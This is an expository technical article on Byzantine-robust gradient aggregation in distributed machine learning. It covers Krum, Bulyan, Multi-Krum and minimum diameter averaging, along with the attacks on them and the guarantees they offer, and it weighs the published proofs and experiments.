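# Rachid Guerraoui on robust aggregation in high dimensions and minimum diameter averaging

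## Training with untrusted machines: the problem and the first solution, up to 2017

Training a large machine-learning model on one machine would take too long, so engineers split the work among many. Each machine uses its share of the data to calculate how the model should change, and a central machine combines these proposed changes into one. Robust aggregation is the study of how to combine them when some are wrong because of faults or sabotage.

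Rachid Guerraoui, a professor at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, came to this problem from distributed computing, the study of many computers working on one task. Researchers in that field have long worried about machines that keep running and send out arbitrary messages instead of simply crashing. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease named this kind of failure the Byzantine fault in a 1982 paper about generals of a Byzantine army, some of them traitors. In a 2025 interview with ACM, the professional society for computing, Guerraoui said that he and his students and postdocs "defined the notion of Byzantine Machine Learning".

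### Workers, a server and the gradients between them

Here, a model is a list of numbers, called its parameters, and the dimension, d, is the length of that list. In *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension*, El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2019) put d as high as 10⁹ or 10¹¹ for large models, and even the small image classifier in their experiments had 431,080 parameters.

A cost function measures how wrong the model's answers are on the data. Its gradient is a vector with one entry per parameter, and it points in the direction in which the cost rises fastest, so a small step in the opposite direction improves the model. Computing the exact gradient requires a pass over the whole data set. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, instead estimates it from a small random sample called a mini-batch. The estimate is noisy but correct on average.

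With many machines, training goes in rounds:

1. The server sends the current parameters to n workers.
2. Each worker draws a mini-batch, computes a gradient from it and sends the gradient back.
3. The server turns the n gradients into one by means of an aggregation rule, and subtracts a small multiple of the result from the parameters.

The usual aggregation rule is to average the gradients. Gradients from honest workers vary independently around the true gradient, so their errors partly cancel, and the average of n of them has only 1/√n of the noise of a single gradient. When every worker is honest and the machines stay synchronized, no other rule trains the model in fewer rounds.

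Now suppose that up to f of the n workers are Byzantine. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) lists software bugs, network delays and skewed local data as possible causes, as well as attackers. Because a proof has to cover the worst case, *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) assumes an attacker who sees everything, including the aggregation rule and the honest gradients of the current round, before choosing what to send. The attacker cannot tamper with the server, impersonate honest workers or delay their messages, so it can do harm only through the gradients of the f workers.

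The classical remedy for Byzantine machines in distributed computing is to make all machines perform the same computation and agree on the result. This suits distributed training poorly, because repeating every calculation on every worker defeats the purpose of having many workers. If the workers only vote on an update, they cannot check that anyone computed it from real data.

### How one worker can control an average

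In a simple example, five workers train a model with a single parameter. Four are honest and send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5, which add up to 4.4. An attacker controls the fifth and wants the average to be −10. The five numbers must add up to −50, so the fifth worker sends −50 − 4.4 = −54.4. The server averages the five numbers and gets −10. It then moves the parameter in the wrong direction, about nine times as far as the honest average of 1.1 would have moved it.

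To make the average equal any target U, the false worker sends n times U minus the sum of the other gradients. With d parameters, it does this in every coordinate at once. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, the longer preprint on the same work, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved more generally that any weighted sum of the gradients with non-zero weights gives a single Byzantine worker full control of the result.

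A person looking at those five numbers would throw out −54.4 at once. Turning that judgement into a rule is difficult because the rule must work on vectors with millions of entries, and an attacker who knows it must not be able to exploit it.

### Krum

The obvious rule, picking the gradient with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others, tolerates one Byzantine worker but not two. Suppose a fifth honest worker joins with 1.1, so that the honest gradients add up to 5.5, and the attacker controls two more workers. One sends 100 and the other sends 594.5, which brings the average of all seven gradients to exactly 100. The average is the point with the smallest sum of squared distances to the gradients, so the server picks the false gradient of 100.

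The trick works because the rule counts distances to gradients that are absurdly far away. Krum, which Guerraoui and his three co-authors named after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire, ignores those distances:

1. For each gradient, the server finds its n−f−2 nearest neighbours among the other gradients.
2. It adds up the squared distances to those neighbours. The sum is the gradient's score.
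3. It takes the gradient with the lowest score and discards the rest.

The rule requires n to be at least 2f+3, so five workers are just enough for f = 1, and each gradient is then scored on its distances to its two nearest neighbours. In the first example, the gradient 1.0 scores 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, the gradients 1.1, 0.8 and 1.5 score 0.10, 0.13 and 0.41, and the false −54.4 scores over 6,000. The server uses 1.0 because it has the lowest score. In the seven-worker example, each score is based on three neighbours, and the false gradient of 100 scores about 29,000, while every honest gradient scores less than 1.

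Krum also takes little computation. Its running time grows with n² but only in proportion to d, which matters when d runs to billions. Guerraoui and his coauthors had considered looking for the most tightly packed group of n−f gradients, but rejected the idea because the number of groups to check grows exponentially.

In *Brief Announcement*, a short version for a distributed-computing conference, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues called Krum the first provably Byzantine-tolerant aggregation rule for distributed stochastic gradient descent. Krum does seem to have been first, though narrowly. Lili Su and Nitin Vaidya had treated a related problem in 2016, but only for models with one parameter. In May 2017, two months after the Krum preprint, *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* offered a separate defence with its own proof. In this method, the server averages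 the gradients in batches and then takes the geometric median of the batch averages, which is the point with the smallest total distance to them.

### What the proof guarantees

Krum can select a false gradient, but the proof shows that this happens only when the false gradient is near the honest ones. If the fifth worker in the example sends 1.05 instead of −54.4, its gradient has the lowest score and Krum selects it.

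Suppose the rule selects a Byzantine gradient. Its score is then no higher than that of any honest gradient. An honest gradient's score counts its n−f−2 nearest neighbours and leaves out the other f+1 gradients. At most f workers are Byzantine, so at least one of those f+1 gradients is honest, and every neighbour, even a Byzantine one, is no farther away than that honest gradient. Distances between honest gradients therefore bound the honest score, and so the score of the selected Byzantine gradient. This limits how far the selected gradient can be from the honest ones only if at least one of its neighbours is honest. At most f of its n−f−2 neighbours are Byzantine, so at least n−2f−2 are honest, and that number is positive only when n is at least 2f+3.

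To put this as a formula, write g for the true gradient, ‖g‖ for its length and s for the noise per coordinate, meaning the typical spread of honest gradients in one entry of the vector. The honest gradients have to be independent, come from the same distribution and be right on average. Blanchard and colleagues then prove that the expected output of Krum, averaged over the random mini-batches, lies within a distance η·s√d of g, where

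η² = 2 · ( n − f + ( f(n−f−2) + f²(n−f−1) ) / (n−2f−2) ).

The guarantee needs this distance to be shorter than the gradient itself:

‖g‖ > η(n,f) · s√d.

If this condition holds, the expected output stays within an angle α of the true gradient, with sin α = η·s√d / ‖g‖. This angle is below 90 degrees, so the average step still lowers the loss. When g is twice as long as the condition requires, the angle is at most 30 degrees. A second, more technical part of the guarantee limits how much the output can vary around its average.

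With 11 workers, 2 of them Byzantine, the fraction is (14 + 32)/5 = 9.2, so η² = 2 × (9 + 9.2) = 36.4 and η is about 6.0. For a model with d = 1,000,000 parameters, √d is 1,000, and the true gradient has to be about 6,000 times as long as the noise in one coordinate. The requirement climbs steeply as f approaches the largest number that Krum allows:

| Byzantine workers out of 11 | η | Least length of g, in units of s, at d = 1,000,000 |
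|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 6,000 |
| 3 | 8.4 | 8,400 |
| 4 | 15.7 | 15,700 |

The factor √d arises because Krum uses only the total distance between gradients, which grows as √d when the difference per coordinate is fixed. For example, two gradients that differ by s in each of a million coordinates are 1,000·s apart. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) states the same condition in terms of total noise, so d does not appear in its formula.

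The figure of 6,000 somewhat overstates the difficulty, because the length of g also adds up over coordinates. If the entries of g are all of similar size, √d cancels and a typical entry only has to be six times as large as its noise. That is still hard to achieve with a mini-batch. The noise falls only with the square root of the batch size, so each worker has to process four times as many examples to halve it.

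### Whether the condition holds in practice

The condition is bound to fail late in training, because the true gradient shrinks towards zero near a good solution while the noise does not. Blanchard and colleagues therefore interpret their convergence theorem as guaranteeing that training reaches a region where the cost is "almost flat", with a gradient of norm at most η·s√d. Inside that region, Byzantine workers can use the noise to bias the result. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that practitioners normally stop training around that point, and that an attack matters only if it blocks progress in the early steps.

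The group's own measurements weaken that reply, because they suggest that the condition does not hold early in training. In *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis (2019) estimated the noise of honest gradients over the first 100 steps. They compared it with what the proof requires for Multi-Krum, the variant that averages several of the lowest-scoring gradients instead of using one. With 18 workers and f = 5, the total noise has to stay below about 8% (1/η) of the length of the gradient. Even with 256 examples per batch, the largest size they tried, the noise was too high. Minimum diameter averaging, the rule that averages the most tightly packed group of n−f gradients, has a looser condition, which was met in some settings. They tested only one academic model and data set, and when the condition fails, the theorem no longer rules out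 a successful attack, but an attack may still fail. Still, they concluded that Multi-Krum, though widely used, does not seem to give any practical guarantee.

Krum also has a more ordinary drawback, which is that it discards all gradients but one and so loses the noise reduction that made averaging attractive. NIPS (2017), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, put its reviews online. One reviewer knew of no earlier paper that took this view of fault tolerance. Another voted against acceptance because Krum performed far worse than averaging when nobody attacked and showed an advantage only when a third of the workers were Byzantine. The same reviewer objected that the data sets, of 60,000 and 4,601 items, were far too small to need distributed training. The paper had already outlined a variant that averages several gradients, and according to *Byzantine Machine Learning*,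 by Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), practitioners now prefer it.

The 2017 paper left open whether η could be smaller, and Bareilles and colleagues showed that it can. They bound the squared distance between Krum's output and the average of the honest gradients by a multiple of those gradients' spread. For a version of Krum that counts one more neighbour, the multiple is at most 5.83·(n−f)/(n−2f), or about 7.5 with 11 workers and f = 2. Its square root is about 2.7, compared with 6.0 in the original proof, so in the million-parameter example the gradient would need to be about 2,700 times the noise in one coordinate instead of 6,000. But their bound uses the total spread over all coordinates, so it still contains the factor √d, which Guerraoui's group exploited in an attack in 2018.

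## How dimension gives an attacker room, and the Bulyan rules, 2018 to 2021

Krum's theorem guarantees that training converges to a nearly flat region of the cost function. In 2018, El Mhamdi and colleagues showed that an attacker can let training converge to such a region and still ruin the model. Their attack exploits the factor √d in Krum's noise condition.

### One large error that looks like many small ones

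The server computes the distance between two gradients by squaring their difference in each coordinate, adding the squares and taking the square root. Two gradients that differ slightly in every coordinate can therefore be as far apart as two that differ greatly in just one. Honest gradients differ slightly in every coordinate, so an attacker can make a large change to a single coordinate and be no farther from an honest gradient than another honest gradient would be.

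If a model has d = 1,000,000 parameters and honest gradients scatter independently with spread s in each coordinate, two honest gradients typically differ by √2·s per coordinate, so they are √2·s·√d, or about 1,414·s, apart. The attacker takes the average of the honest gradients and adds an error γ to one coordinate. The squared distance from this false gradient to an honest one is about s²d + γ², while the squared distance between two honest gradients is 2s²d. These distances are equal when γ = s√d, so the false gradient can be wrong by 1,000·s in one coordinate and still be as close to the honest gradients as they are to one another.

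Krum gives the attacker even more room, because all f Byzantine workers can send the same vector. When n = 2f+3, Krum scores each gradient on its f+1 nearest neighbours. A false gradient has f−1 copies at distance zero, so only two honest neighbours add to its score. Setting that score, 2(s²d + γ²), equal to an honest score of (f+1)·2s²d gives γ = s√(fd). With 18 Byzantine workers and a million parameters, γ is about 4,200·s.

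This is consistent with Krum's proof, which allows the output to stray from the true gradient by η·s√d. The attacker puts all of that permitted error into one parameter. Changing the measure of distance does not help. If the server looks only at the largest difference in any coordinate, a single huge error stands out, but the attacker can instead shift every coordinate by a moderate amount. When El Mhamdi and colleagues tried this measure on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, every rule they tested produced a useless model.

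### Why convergence is not enough

The cost function of a neural network has many points where the gradient is zero, and the model is far worse at some of them than at others. A convergence theorem does not show which kind training will reach. This causes little trouble in ordinary training, because small random errors in every coordinate tend to move the model away from the poor points. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that a clumsy Byzantine worker can speed up training in this way. But a large error in the same coordinate, round after round, moves the model into a region that honest training rarely visits. If all the zero-gradient points there are poor, honest gradients will only lead the model to one of them.

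The 2018 experiments fit this account. El Mhamdi and colleagues attacked Krum and the medoid rule, which picks the gradient with the smallest sum of distances to the others. On MNIST, with 30 honest and 27 Byzantine workers and a network of about 80,000 parameters, the attack lasted only the first 50 rounds, but the model was still useless 950 rounds later under both rules. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, 21 honest and 18 Byzantine workers trained a network with a million parameters, and the attack continued throughout. After 1,000 rounds, Krum's accuracy was down by 33%, and the medoid rule had produced no useful model. Minimum diameter averaging, under the name Brute, kept its accuracy in a smaller test.

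These are the largest numbers of Byzantine workers that Krum allows. Both rules also failed on MNIST with a smaller share, 9 Byzantine workers and 30 honest ones, at a learning rate of 1. (The learning rate is the multiple of the gradient that the server subtracts in each round.) At a rate of 0.2, both rules withstood the attack, but training was needlessly slow.

### Bulyan

In the same paper, the group proposed a rule called Bulyan, after a Byzantine general who betrayed the empire. It needs n to be at least 4f+3 and works on top of another rule, usually Krum:

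1. The server runs Krum on the received gradients, moves the chosen gradient into a selection, and runs Krum again on the rest. It repeats this until it has selected n−2f gradients.
2. In each coordinate, it finds the median of the selected values.
3. It averages the n−4f values closest to that median. The averages from all coordinates form the output.

With 39 workers and f = 9, Bulyan selects 21 gradients and averages three values in each coordinate.

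At most f of the selected gradients are Byzantine, which is less than half, so the median in every coordinate lies between honest values. At least n−3f of the selected gradients are honest, which is more than the number of values Bulyan keeps in each coordinate. A false value therefore survives only if it is at least as close to the median as some honest value that the server drops, which rules out an error of 1,000·s in one coordinate.

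In their proof, El Mhamdi and colleagues go slightly further and state that every value Bulyan keeps lies between two honest ones, which is not always true. With n = 7 and f = 1, Bulyan selects five gradients and keeps three values per coordinate. Suppose the honest values are −10, −10, 0 and 1, and the false value is 9. The median is 0, the three closest values are 0, 1 and 9, and their average of 3.3 is higher than any of the four honest values. The error is still smaller than the disagreement among the honest workers, which is all that the bound on each coordinate requires.

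They write this bound as O(σ/√d), and in the abstract as O(1/√d). Here σ is the total noise, s√d, so σ/√d equals s if the noise is about equal in all coordinates. Each coordinate of the output therefore stays within some multiple of s of the honest values. That multiple does not depend on d, so the bound does not shrink as models grow, despite the √d in the denominator. Under this bound, the attacker's margin in any one coordinate of a million-parameter model falls from about 1,000·s to the order of s.

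Bulyan stops an attacker from concentrating the error in a few coordinates, but the attacker can still spread it across all of them. The error of the whole vector therefore does not improve in the same way. If the attacker shifts each of the million coordinates by s, the whole vector shifts by s√d, or 1,000·s.

In the 2018 tests, the attacker did not use that option, but used the attack that Bulyan was designed to stop. With 30 honest and 9 Byzantine workers, Bulyan was as accurate on MNIST as an average of the honest gradients alone, and on CIFAR-10 it was the only one of the three rules that the attack did not affect. Without any attack, with 39 honest workers and f still set to 9, Bulyan learned almost as fast as averaging once each worker used about 24 images per batch on MNIST, or 36 on CIFAR-10.

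### Multi-Krum and multi-Bulyan

Averaging only three values when 30 workers are honest wastes most of their work. In *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension*, the same three researchers tried to recover the lost speed. Damaskinos, El-Mhamdi and colleagues had sketched the idea in *AGGREGATHOR* (2019) without analysing it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues posted a first version of the analysis in May 2019, with proofs but no experiments. The February 2021 revision includes experiments and a response to a new attack.

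It also defines two levels of protection. A rule has weak Byzantine resilience if training converges, with probability one, to a point where the gradient is zero. It has strong Byzantine resilience if it also keeps each coordinate of its output within O(1/√d) of the same coordinate in some honest gradient. As with Bulyan, this margin is of order s when the noise per coordinate is fixed.

Multi-Krum computes the same scores as Krum and averages the n−f−2 gradients with the lowest scores. To prove that Multi-Krum is weakly resilient, El-Mhamdi and colleagues start from the fact that Krum's output, averaged over the mini-batches, lies in a cone around the true gradient. They argue that every gradient in the average, even the worst-scoring one, also lies in such a cone. A cone of less than 90 degrees is convex, so the average of vectors inside it is inside it too.

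One step of this proof wrongly assumes that no honest gradient scores lower than the worst-scoring gradient in the average, which is true only of the best-scoring one. However, multi-Krum leaves out f+2 gradients, at least two of which are honest and score no lower than any gradient it uses. That should be enough to prove a similar bound with a larger constant. El-Mhamdi no longer seems to count the argument as a proof, since he, Bareilles and colleagues wrote in 2026 that nobody before them had given multi-Krum a theoretical guarantee. Their bound is better than the one for Krum. With 11 workers and f = 2, the squared error of an average of seven gradients is at most about 5.4 times the honest spread, compared with 7.5 for Krum.

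Multi-Bulyan combines this rule with Bulyan:

1. The server runs multi-Krum on the received gradients and stores two results, namely the single lowest-scoring gradient and the average of the low-scoring ones.
2. It removes the lowest-scoring gradient and repeats the step until it has n−2f−2 results of each kind.
3. In each coordinate, it takes the median of the single gradients. It then looks at the stored averages and outputs the mean of the n−4f−2 values closest to that median.

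The server makes two fewer selections than in 2018, which corrects a small error. The older procedure left only 2f+1 gradients for the last run of Krum, which requires 2f+3.

With n = 11 and f = 2, the server runs multi-Krum five times, on 11, 10, 9, 8 and 7 gradients, and stores averages of 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3 gradients. In each coordinate it then keeps one value, which is itself an average of three to seven gradients.

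El-Mhamdi and colleagues give three different figures for how much speed this recovers. They measure speed as the number of steps that averaging needs divided by the number that the rule needs, when nobody attacks. The figure is (n−f)/n in the abstract, about (n−2f)/n in the introduction and (n−2f−2)/n in the theorem. For 11 workers and f = 2, these are 82%, 64% and 45%. By the theorem's figure, multi-Bulyan needs 2.2 times as many steps as averaging, while Krum needs up to 11 times as many. When f is tiny compared with n, all three formulas approach 100%.

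The server's work grows as n²d, no faster than for Krum, because the server can compute the distances between gradients once and reuse them in every run of multi-Krum. The authors call the rule fast in high dimension because this work grows linearly in d, as it does for averaging.

They timed Multi-Bulyan on a graphics processor against the coordinate-wise median in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, using random vectors as gradients. Multi-Bulyan was faster with up to 9 workers at d = 100,000, 13 at d = 1 million and 15 at d = 10 million. With more workers, the n² factor in its running time made it slower than the median. They argue that a standard server can rarely handle more than about 20 workers.

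In their other experiment, 11 workers trained an image classifier on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 pictures of clothing, with f = 2. Multi-Krum and multi-Bulyan came close to the accuracy of averaging, and the median did worse. Nobody attacked the training, so the experiment measures only how much accuracy is lost by using these rules instead of averaging when there is no attack. It does not test the 45% figure, because the authors recorded the best accuracy within 3,000 steps rather than the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy.

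### How expensive the attack is

El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest that weak resilience may be enough in practice, because the √d attack takes so much computation. The attacker has to collect all the honest gradients and search for the most harmful vector that the rule will still select. They estimate that this takes at least n·d/ε operations for a precision of ε. With 100 workers, a billion parameters and a precision of 10⁻⁹, that is about 10²⁰ operations per step.

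El Mhamdi and colleagues give a reason to doubt this in their own 2018 paper, where they remark that the attacker may not need the honest gradients. Honest gradients are correct on average, so a Byzantine worker can compute a gradient from its own data and add the error to one coordinate. It can estimate s from a few mini-batches and choose an error safely below s√d, which adds little to the computation an honest worker does.

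Even an attacker who wants the largest possible error can find it with little computation. The only unknown is a single number, γ, which the attacker can narrow down by repeated halving. About 30 trials give a precision of 10⁻⁹, and each trial runs Krum once, which takes about n²d = 10¹³ operations. The total is about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations, several hundred thousand times fewer than 10²⁰. The computation the attack requires is therefore a poor reason to settle for weak resilience.

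### Small errors in every coordinate

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, exploited the small error that Bulyan still allows in every coordinate. Their Byzantine workers estimate the mean and spread of each coordinate from their own data, then all send the same vector, in which every coordinate differs from the mean by a small multiple z of the spread. At z = 1 the squared distance to an honest gradient is about s²d + s²d, the same as between two honest gradients, so distance gives Krum no basis for rejecting the vector. Trimming each coordinate does not help either, because many honest values lie just as far from the mean.

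They used the same CIFAR-10 network as the Bulyan paper, with 51 workers, a fifth of them corrupt, and z = 1. Without an attack, the model reached 59.6% accuracy. The attack cut accuracy by 66% under Krum, to about 20%, and by 52% under Bulyan, to about 29%. Plain averaging lost only 28%, less than any of the defences, because it dilutes the error to a fifth of its size.

In the 2021 revision, El-Mhamdi and colleagues answer that the attack works only near convergence, where the noise condition fails anyway. They add that practitioners avoid this situation through early stopping, in which they test the model regularly and keep the version from before its accuracy began to fall.

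They are right that the attack does not refute their theorem. One reviewer made a similar point in comments that NeurIPS (2019), formerly NIPS, put online. The reviewer asked whether it was not a tautology that defences fail outside their assumptions. Another reviewer thought the result might force researchers to reconsider whether robust aggregation is enough.

The claim about convergence is much weaker. Baruch and colleagues' training procedure already returns the version of the model that did best on the test set, so it includes the benefit of early stopping. They also used errors of only 0.2·s to plant a backdoor, a hidden pattern in an image that makes the model give the answer the attacker wants. Under Bulyan on MNIST, the backdoor worked on 99.9% of the images with the pattern, while accuracy on normal images fell only from 96.1% to 95.3%. Early stopping offers no protection here because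 it depends on a clear drop in accuracy.

The most damaging evidence comes from the same three researchers, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault. In *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021), they report that two then-recent attacks, one of them Baruch's, often kept the model from even fitting its training data, let alone coming close to a good solution. They attribute this to the defences' need for gradients with little noise relative to their length. The group's 2019 measurements of noise early in training are consistent with that explanation.

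Their remedy changes what the workers send and keeps the aggregation rule the same. Each worker sends its momentum, a running sum of its gradients in which older gradients count for less. If each gradient counts 0.9 times as much as the one after it and the true gradient barely changes between rounds, the sum is ten times as long as a single gradient, but its noise is only about 2.3 times as large because independent errors partly cancel. The noise relative to the length therefore falls by a factor of more than four.

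El Mhamdi and colleagues tested momentum at the workers in 736 configurations with two attacks and six defences, running each configuration five times. Whenever an attack had cut the best accuracy by at least 20%, momentum raised it, and in more than 60% of those cases raised it by at least 20%.

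## Minimum diameter averaging: how it works and what became of it, 2018 to 2025

Minimum diameter averaging (MDA) works as long as fewer than half of the workers are Byzantine, whereas Bulyan needs more than four workers for every Byzantine one. MDA also averages all the gradients it keeps, while Krum keeps only one. Its weakness is that it is slow to compute. Guerraoui's group rejected the idea for that reason in 2017, but used it as a benchmark in their experiments a year later.

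The idea has a precedent in robust statistics, where Peter Rousseeuw proposed in 1985 to estimate the centre of a cloud of points by finding the smallest ellipsoid that covers about half of them. Bad points cannot move this estimate arbitrarily far unless they make up about half of the data, which is the best any such estimator can do. In their 2018 paper, El Mhamdi and colleagues called their own rule Brute and described it as "reminiscent" of Rousseeuw's. In November 2019, in *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers*, El Mhamdi and colleagues used the present name and credited the rule to Rousseeuw outright. The 2018 wording seems more accurate, since MDA measures distances between pairs of points, not the volume of an ellipsoid.

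### How the rule works

The diameter of a group of gradients is the largest distance between any two of them. The server considers every possible group of n−f gradients, finds the one with the smallest diameter and averages it. If x₁, …, xₙ are the received gradients, the chosen group is

S* = argmin over all S with |S| = n−f of ( max over i, j in S of ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ ),

and the output is the sum of the gradients in S* divided by n−f.

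The rule needs n to be at least 2f+1. With n = 2f, the Byzantine workers could form a group of n−f by themselves. If they all sent the same vector, their group would have diameter zero and they would control the result.

Suppose four honest workers send 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a fifth worker is Byzantine. The server looks for the group of four values with the smallest diameter. If the false value is −10, the honest group has diameter 3 and every other group has a diameter of at least 12, so the server drops −10 and returns the honest mean, 1.5. A false value of −0.9 does more harm. The group −0.9, 0, 1, 2 has diameter 2.9, slightly less than the honest group, so the server drops the honest 3 and returns 0.525. The server would drop any false value below −1. Krum would do worse against −0.9, because it would pick the honest value 0, which is 1.5 away from the honest mean.

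### What it costs

The number of groups is n!/(f!(n−f)!). With 11 workers and f = 5 there are 462, but with 57 workers and f = 27 there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁶. El Mhamdi and colleagues calculated that a server checking a billion groups per second would need more than five months for one training step.

The number of parameters hardly affects this search. The server computes the distance between each pair of gradients once, which takes about n²d operations, and then compares the stored numbers. With 11 workers and a million parameters, the distances take tens of millions of operations and the search takes a few thousand. MDA is therefore practical for a huge model with few workers. The number of groups grows exponentially with n when f is a constant share of n, but only as a power of n when f is fixed. With f = 1, there are n groups.

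### The 2018 test

Brute was the only rule that kept its accuracy in the 2018 attack on CIFAR-10, but the conditions favoured it. Because Brute required so much computation, El Mhamdi and colleagues ran it with only 6 honest and 5 Byzantine workers, while they ran Krum with 21 honest and 18 Byzantine workers. They also used 256 images per batch for Brute and 128 for the other rules, which made the noise s smaller for Brute by a factor of about 1.4.

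A rough calculation separates the effect of the rule from that of the easier conditions. With a million parameters, 18 identical false gradients can get past Krum with an error of about 4,200·s. Under Brute, a false gradient has to stay within the honest diameter, which limits its error to about 1,000·s, and averaging five such gradients with one honest one reduces this to about 830·s. Because s was also smaller in the test of Brute, the attack on it was about seven times weaker than the attack on Krum. With the same batch size and only 5 Byzantine workers, Krum would have allowed an error of about 2,200·s, or 2.7 times Brute's. The rule therefore accounts for a factor of 2.7, and the easier conditions for another 2.7.

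Brute's success also depended on the learning rate. When El Mhamdi and colleagues raised the initial rate from 0.1 to 0.5 in a supplementary test on CIFAR-10, Brute and the other two rules produced useless models for at least 1,000 rounds.

### A looser condition on noise

Like Krum, MDA has a proof that requires the true gradient g to be long enough relative to the noise. The 2018 proof requires (n−f)·‖g‖ to exceed 2f times the expected distance between two honest gradients. That distance is at most √2·s√d, so it is enough that

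‖g‖ > ( √8·f / (n−f) ) · s√d.

*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* states the condition in this form. The proof has a gap because it treats the largest distance between honest gradients as typical. When the noise is independent across many coordinates, all these distances are nearly equal and the gap hardly matters, but it could if a few honest gradients are occasionally far from the rest.

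For 11 workers, the table compares the constant in front of s√d with Krum's and gives the number of groups the server has to check.

| Byzantine workers out of 11 | Groups to check | Constant for MDA | Constant for Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0.28 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 55 | 0.63 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 165 | 1.06 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 330 | 1.62 | 15.7 |
| 5 | 462 | 2.36 | not allowed |

With f = 2, MDA's constant is about a tenth of Krum's. The gap widens as the number of workers grows, because each false gradient has a weight of only 1/(n−f) in MDA's average. With 1,000 workers, one of them Byzantine, the constant is about 0.003 for MDA and 45 for Krum.

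The condition still contains the factor √d. With 11 workers, f = 2 and a million parameters, the gradient has to be about 630 times as long as the noise in one coordinate, compared with 6,000 for Krum. At 100 million parameters, MDA would need a ratio of about 6,300, which is close to what Krum needs at one million. The attack on a single coordinate also still works. Two false gradients with errors just under 1,000·s can both enter the average of nine and shift it by about 220·s, whereas Bulyan keeps the error in each coordinate to the order of s.

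### Byzantine servers

All of this assumes an honest server. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019), in *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning*, dropped that assumption. Their algorithm, ByzSGD, keeps copies of the model on several servers, some of which may be Byzantine:

1. Every server sends its copy to all workers. Each worker takes the median of the copies in every coordinate and computes a gradient for the resulting model.
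2. Every worker sends its gradient to all servers. Each server combines the gradients with MDA and updates its own copy.
3. At regular intervals, the servers exchange their copies, and each server replaces its own with the coordinate-wise median.

The honest servers' copies of the model may diverge slightly between exchanges. Forcing the servers to agree exactly on every update would require extra rounds of messages, each hundreds of megabytes long for a large model.

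ByzSGD also works when messages can take arbitrarily long. A server then cannot tell a slow worker from a silent one, so it can wait for only n−f gradients. Up to f of these may be false, and MDA needs at least 2f+1 gradients, so n has to be at least 3f+1. If g servers are Byzantine, there have to be at least 3g+2 servers in total.

The group chose MDA because its noise condition is looser and because averaging reduces noise. In their tests with 100 examples per batch and one Byzantine worker, the gradients met MDA's condition but not Multi-Krum's. ByzSGD took about 32% longer to converge than ordinary training in TensorFlow, a common machine-learning library. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that the exponential search does little harm because the network, not the processor, limits the speed of distributed training. That is reasonable for a handful of Byzantine workers, but not when the search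 would take five months.

### Learning without a server

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2020) then removed the servers altogether. In *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)*, they studied a network in which every machine, or node, has its own data and its own copy of the model. They proved that learning in such a network is equivalent to a simpler problem, which they called averaging agreement. Each node starts with a vector, and the honest nodes must exchange messages to bring their vectors as close together as required, while their average moves by no more than a constant C times the initial diameter.

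In one of their solutions, every node applies MDA to the vectors it receives, sends out the result and repeats. This requires n to be at least 6f+1, which is stricter than for a single server because the nodes' averages must move closer together even though the nodes work from different lists of vectors. The lists differ because messages arrive at different times and a Byzantine node can send different vectors to different nodes. If messages arrive within a known time, 4f+1 nodes are enough.

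Their other solution trims extreme values in each coordinate and uses a protocol that makes each node send the same vector to all the others. It needs 3f+1 nodes, the fewest possible, but allows a larger error than MDA. With 100 honest nodes and one Byzantine node, the formulas give C = 0.4 for trimming and about 0.03 for MDA. No algorithm for networks with unbounded delays can guarantee a C below 0.02.

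In experiments with f = 1, the MDA version slowed training by a factor of at most 1.7 when all nodes had similar data, and by almost three times as much when their data differed. Trimming slowed training by more than a factor of ten. But with one Byzantine node among ten, MDA has only about ten groups to check, so the experiments provide little evidence of how much computation it needs with more Byzantine nodes.

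El-Mhamdi and colleagues also propose a shortcut that avoids the search. Each node compares the other vectors with its own, drops the f most distant ones and averages the rest. Computation grows only linearly with the number of vectors, and the error is about the same as for MDA when f is small compared with n. The shortcut needs at least 7f+1 nodes, and each honest node must be able to rely on its own data. It does not suit an ordinary server, which computes no gradient of its own.

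### How far the output can be from the honest average

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, gave MDA a guarantee that needs no assumption about noise. For any n vectors, if S is the group of n−f honest ones, the output differs from the average of S by at most

( 2f / (n−f) ) × the diameter of S.

The proof takes three steps:

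1. The chosen group S* and the honest group S each have n−f members, and at most f members of one are missing from the other. Their averages therefore differ by at most f/(n−f) times the largest distance between a member of S* and a member of S.
2. Since n is greater than 2f, the two groups share at least one member. Going through that member, the distance between any vector in S* and any vector in S is at most the sum of the two diameters.
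3. The server chose S* for its small diameter, which is no larger than that of S. The sum is therefore at most twice the diameter of S.

In the example with honest values 0, 1, 2 and 3, the bound is 1.5, and the false value −0.9 caused an error of 0.975. With other honest values, an attacker can almost reach the bound. If the honest workers send 0, 0, 0 and 3 and the false value is −2.9, MDA drops the 3 and returns −0.725. The honest mean is 0.75, so the error is 1.475.

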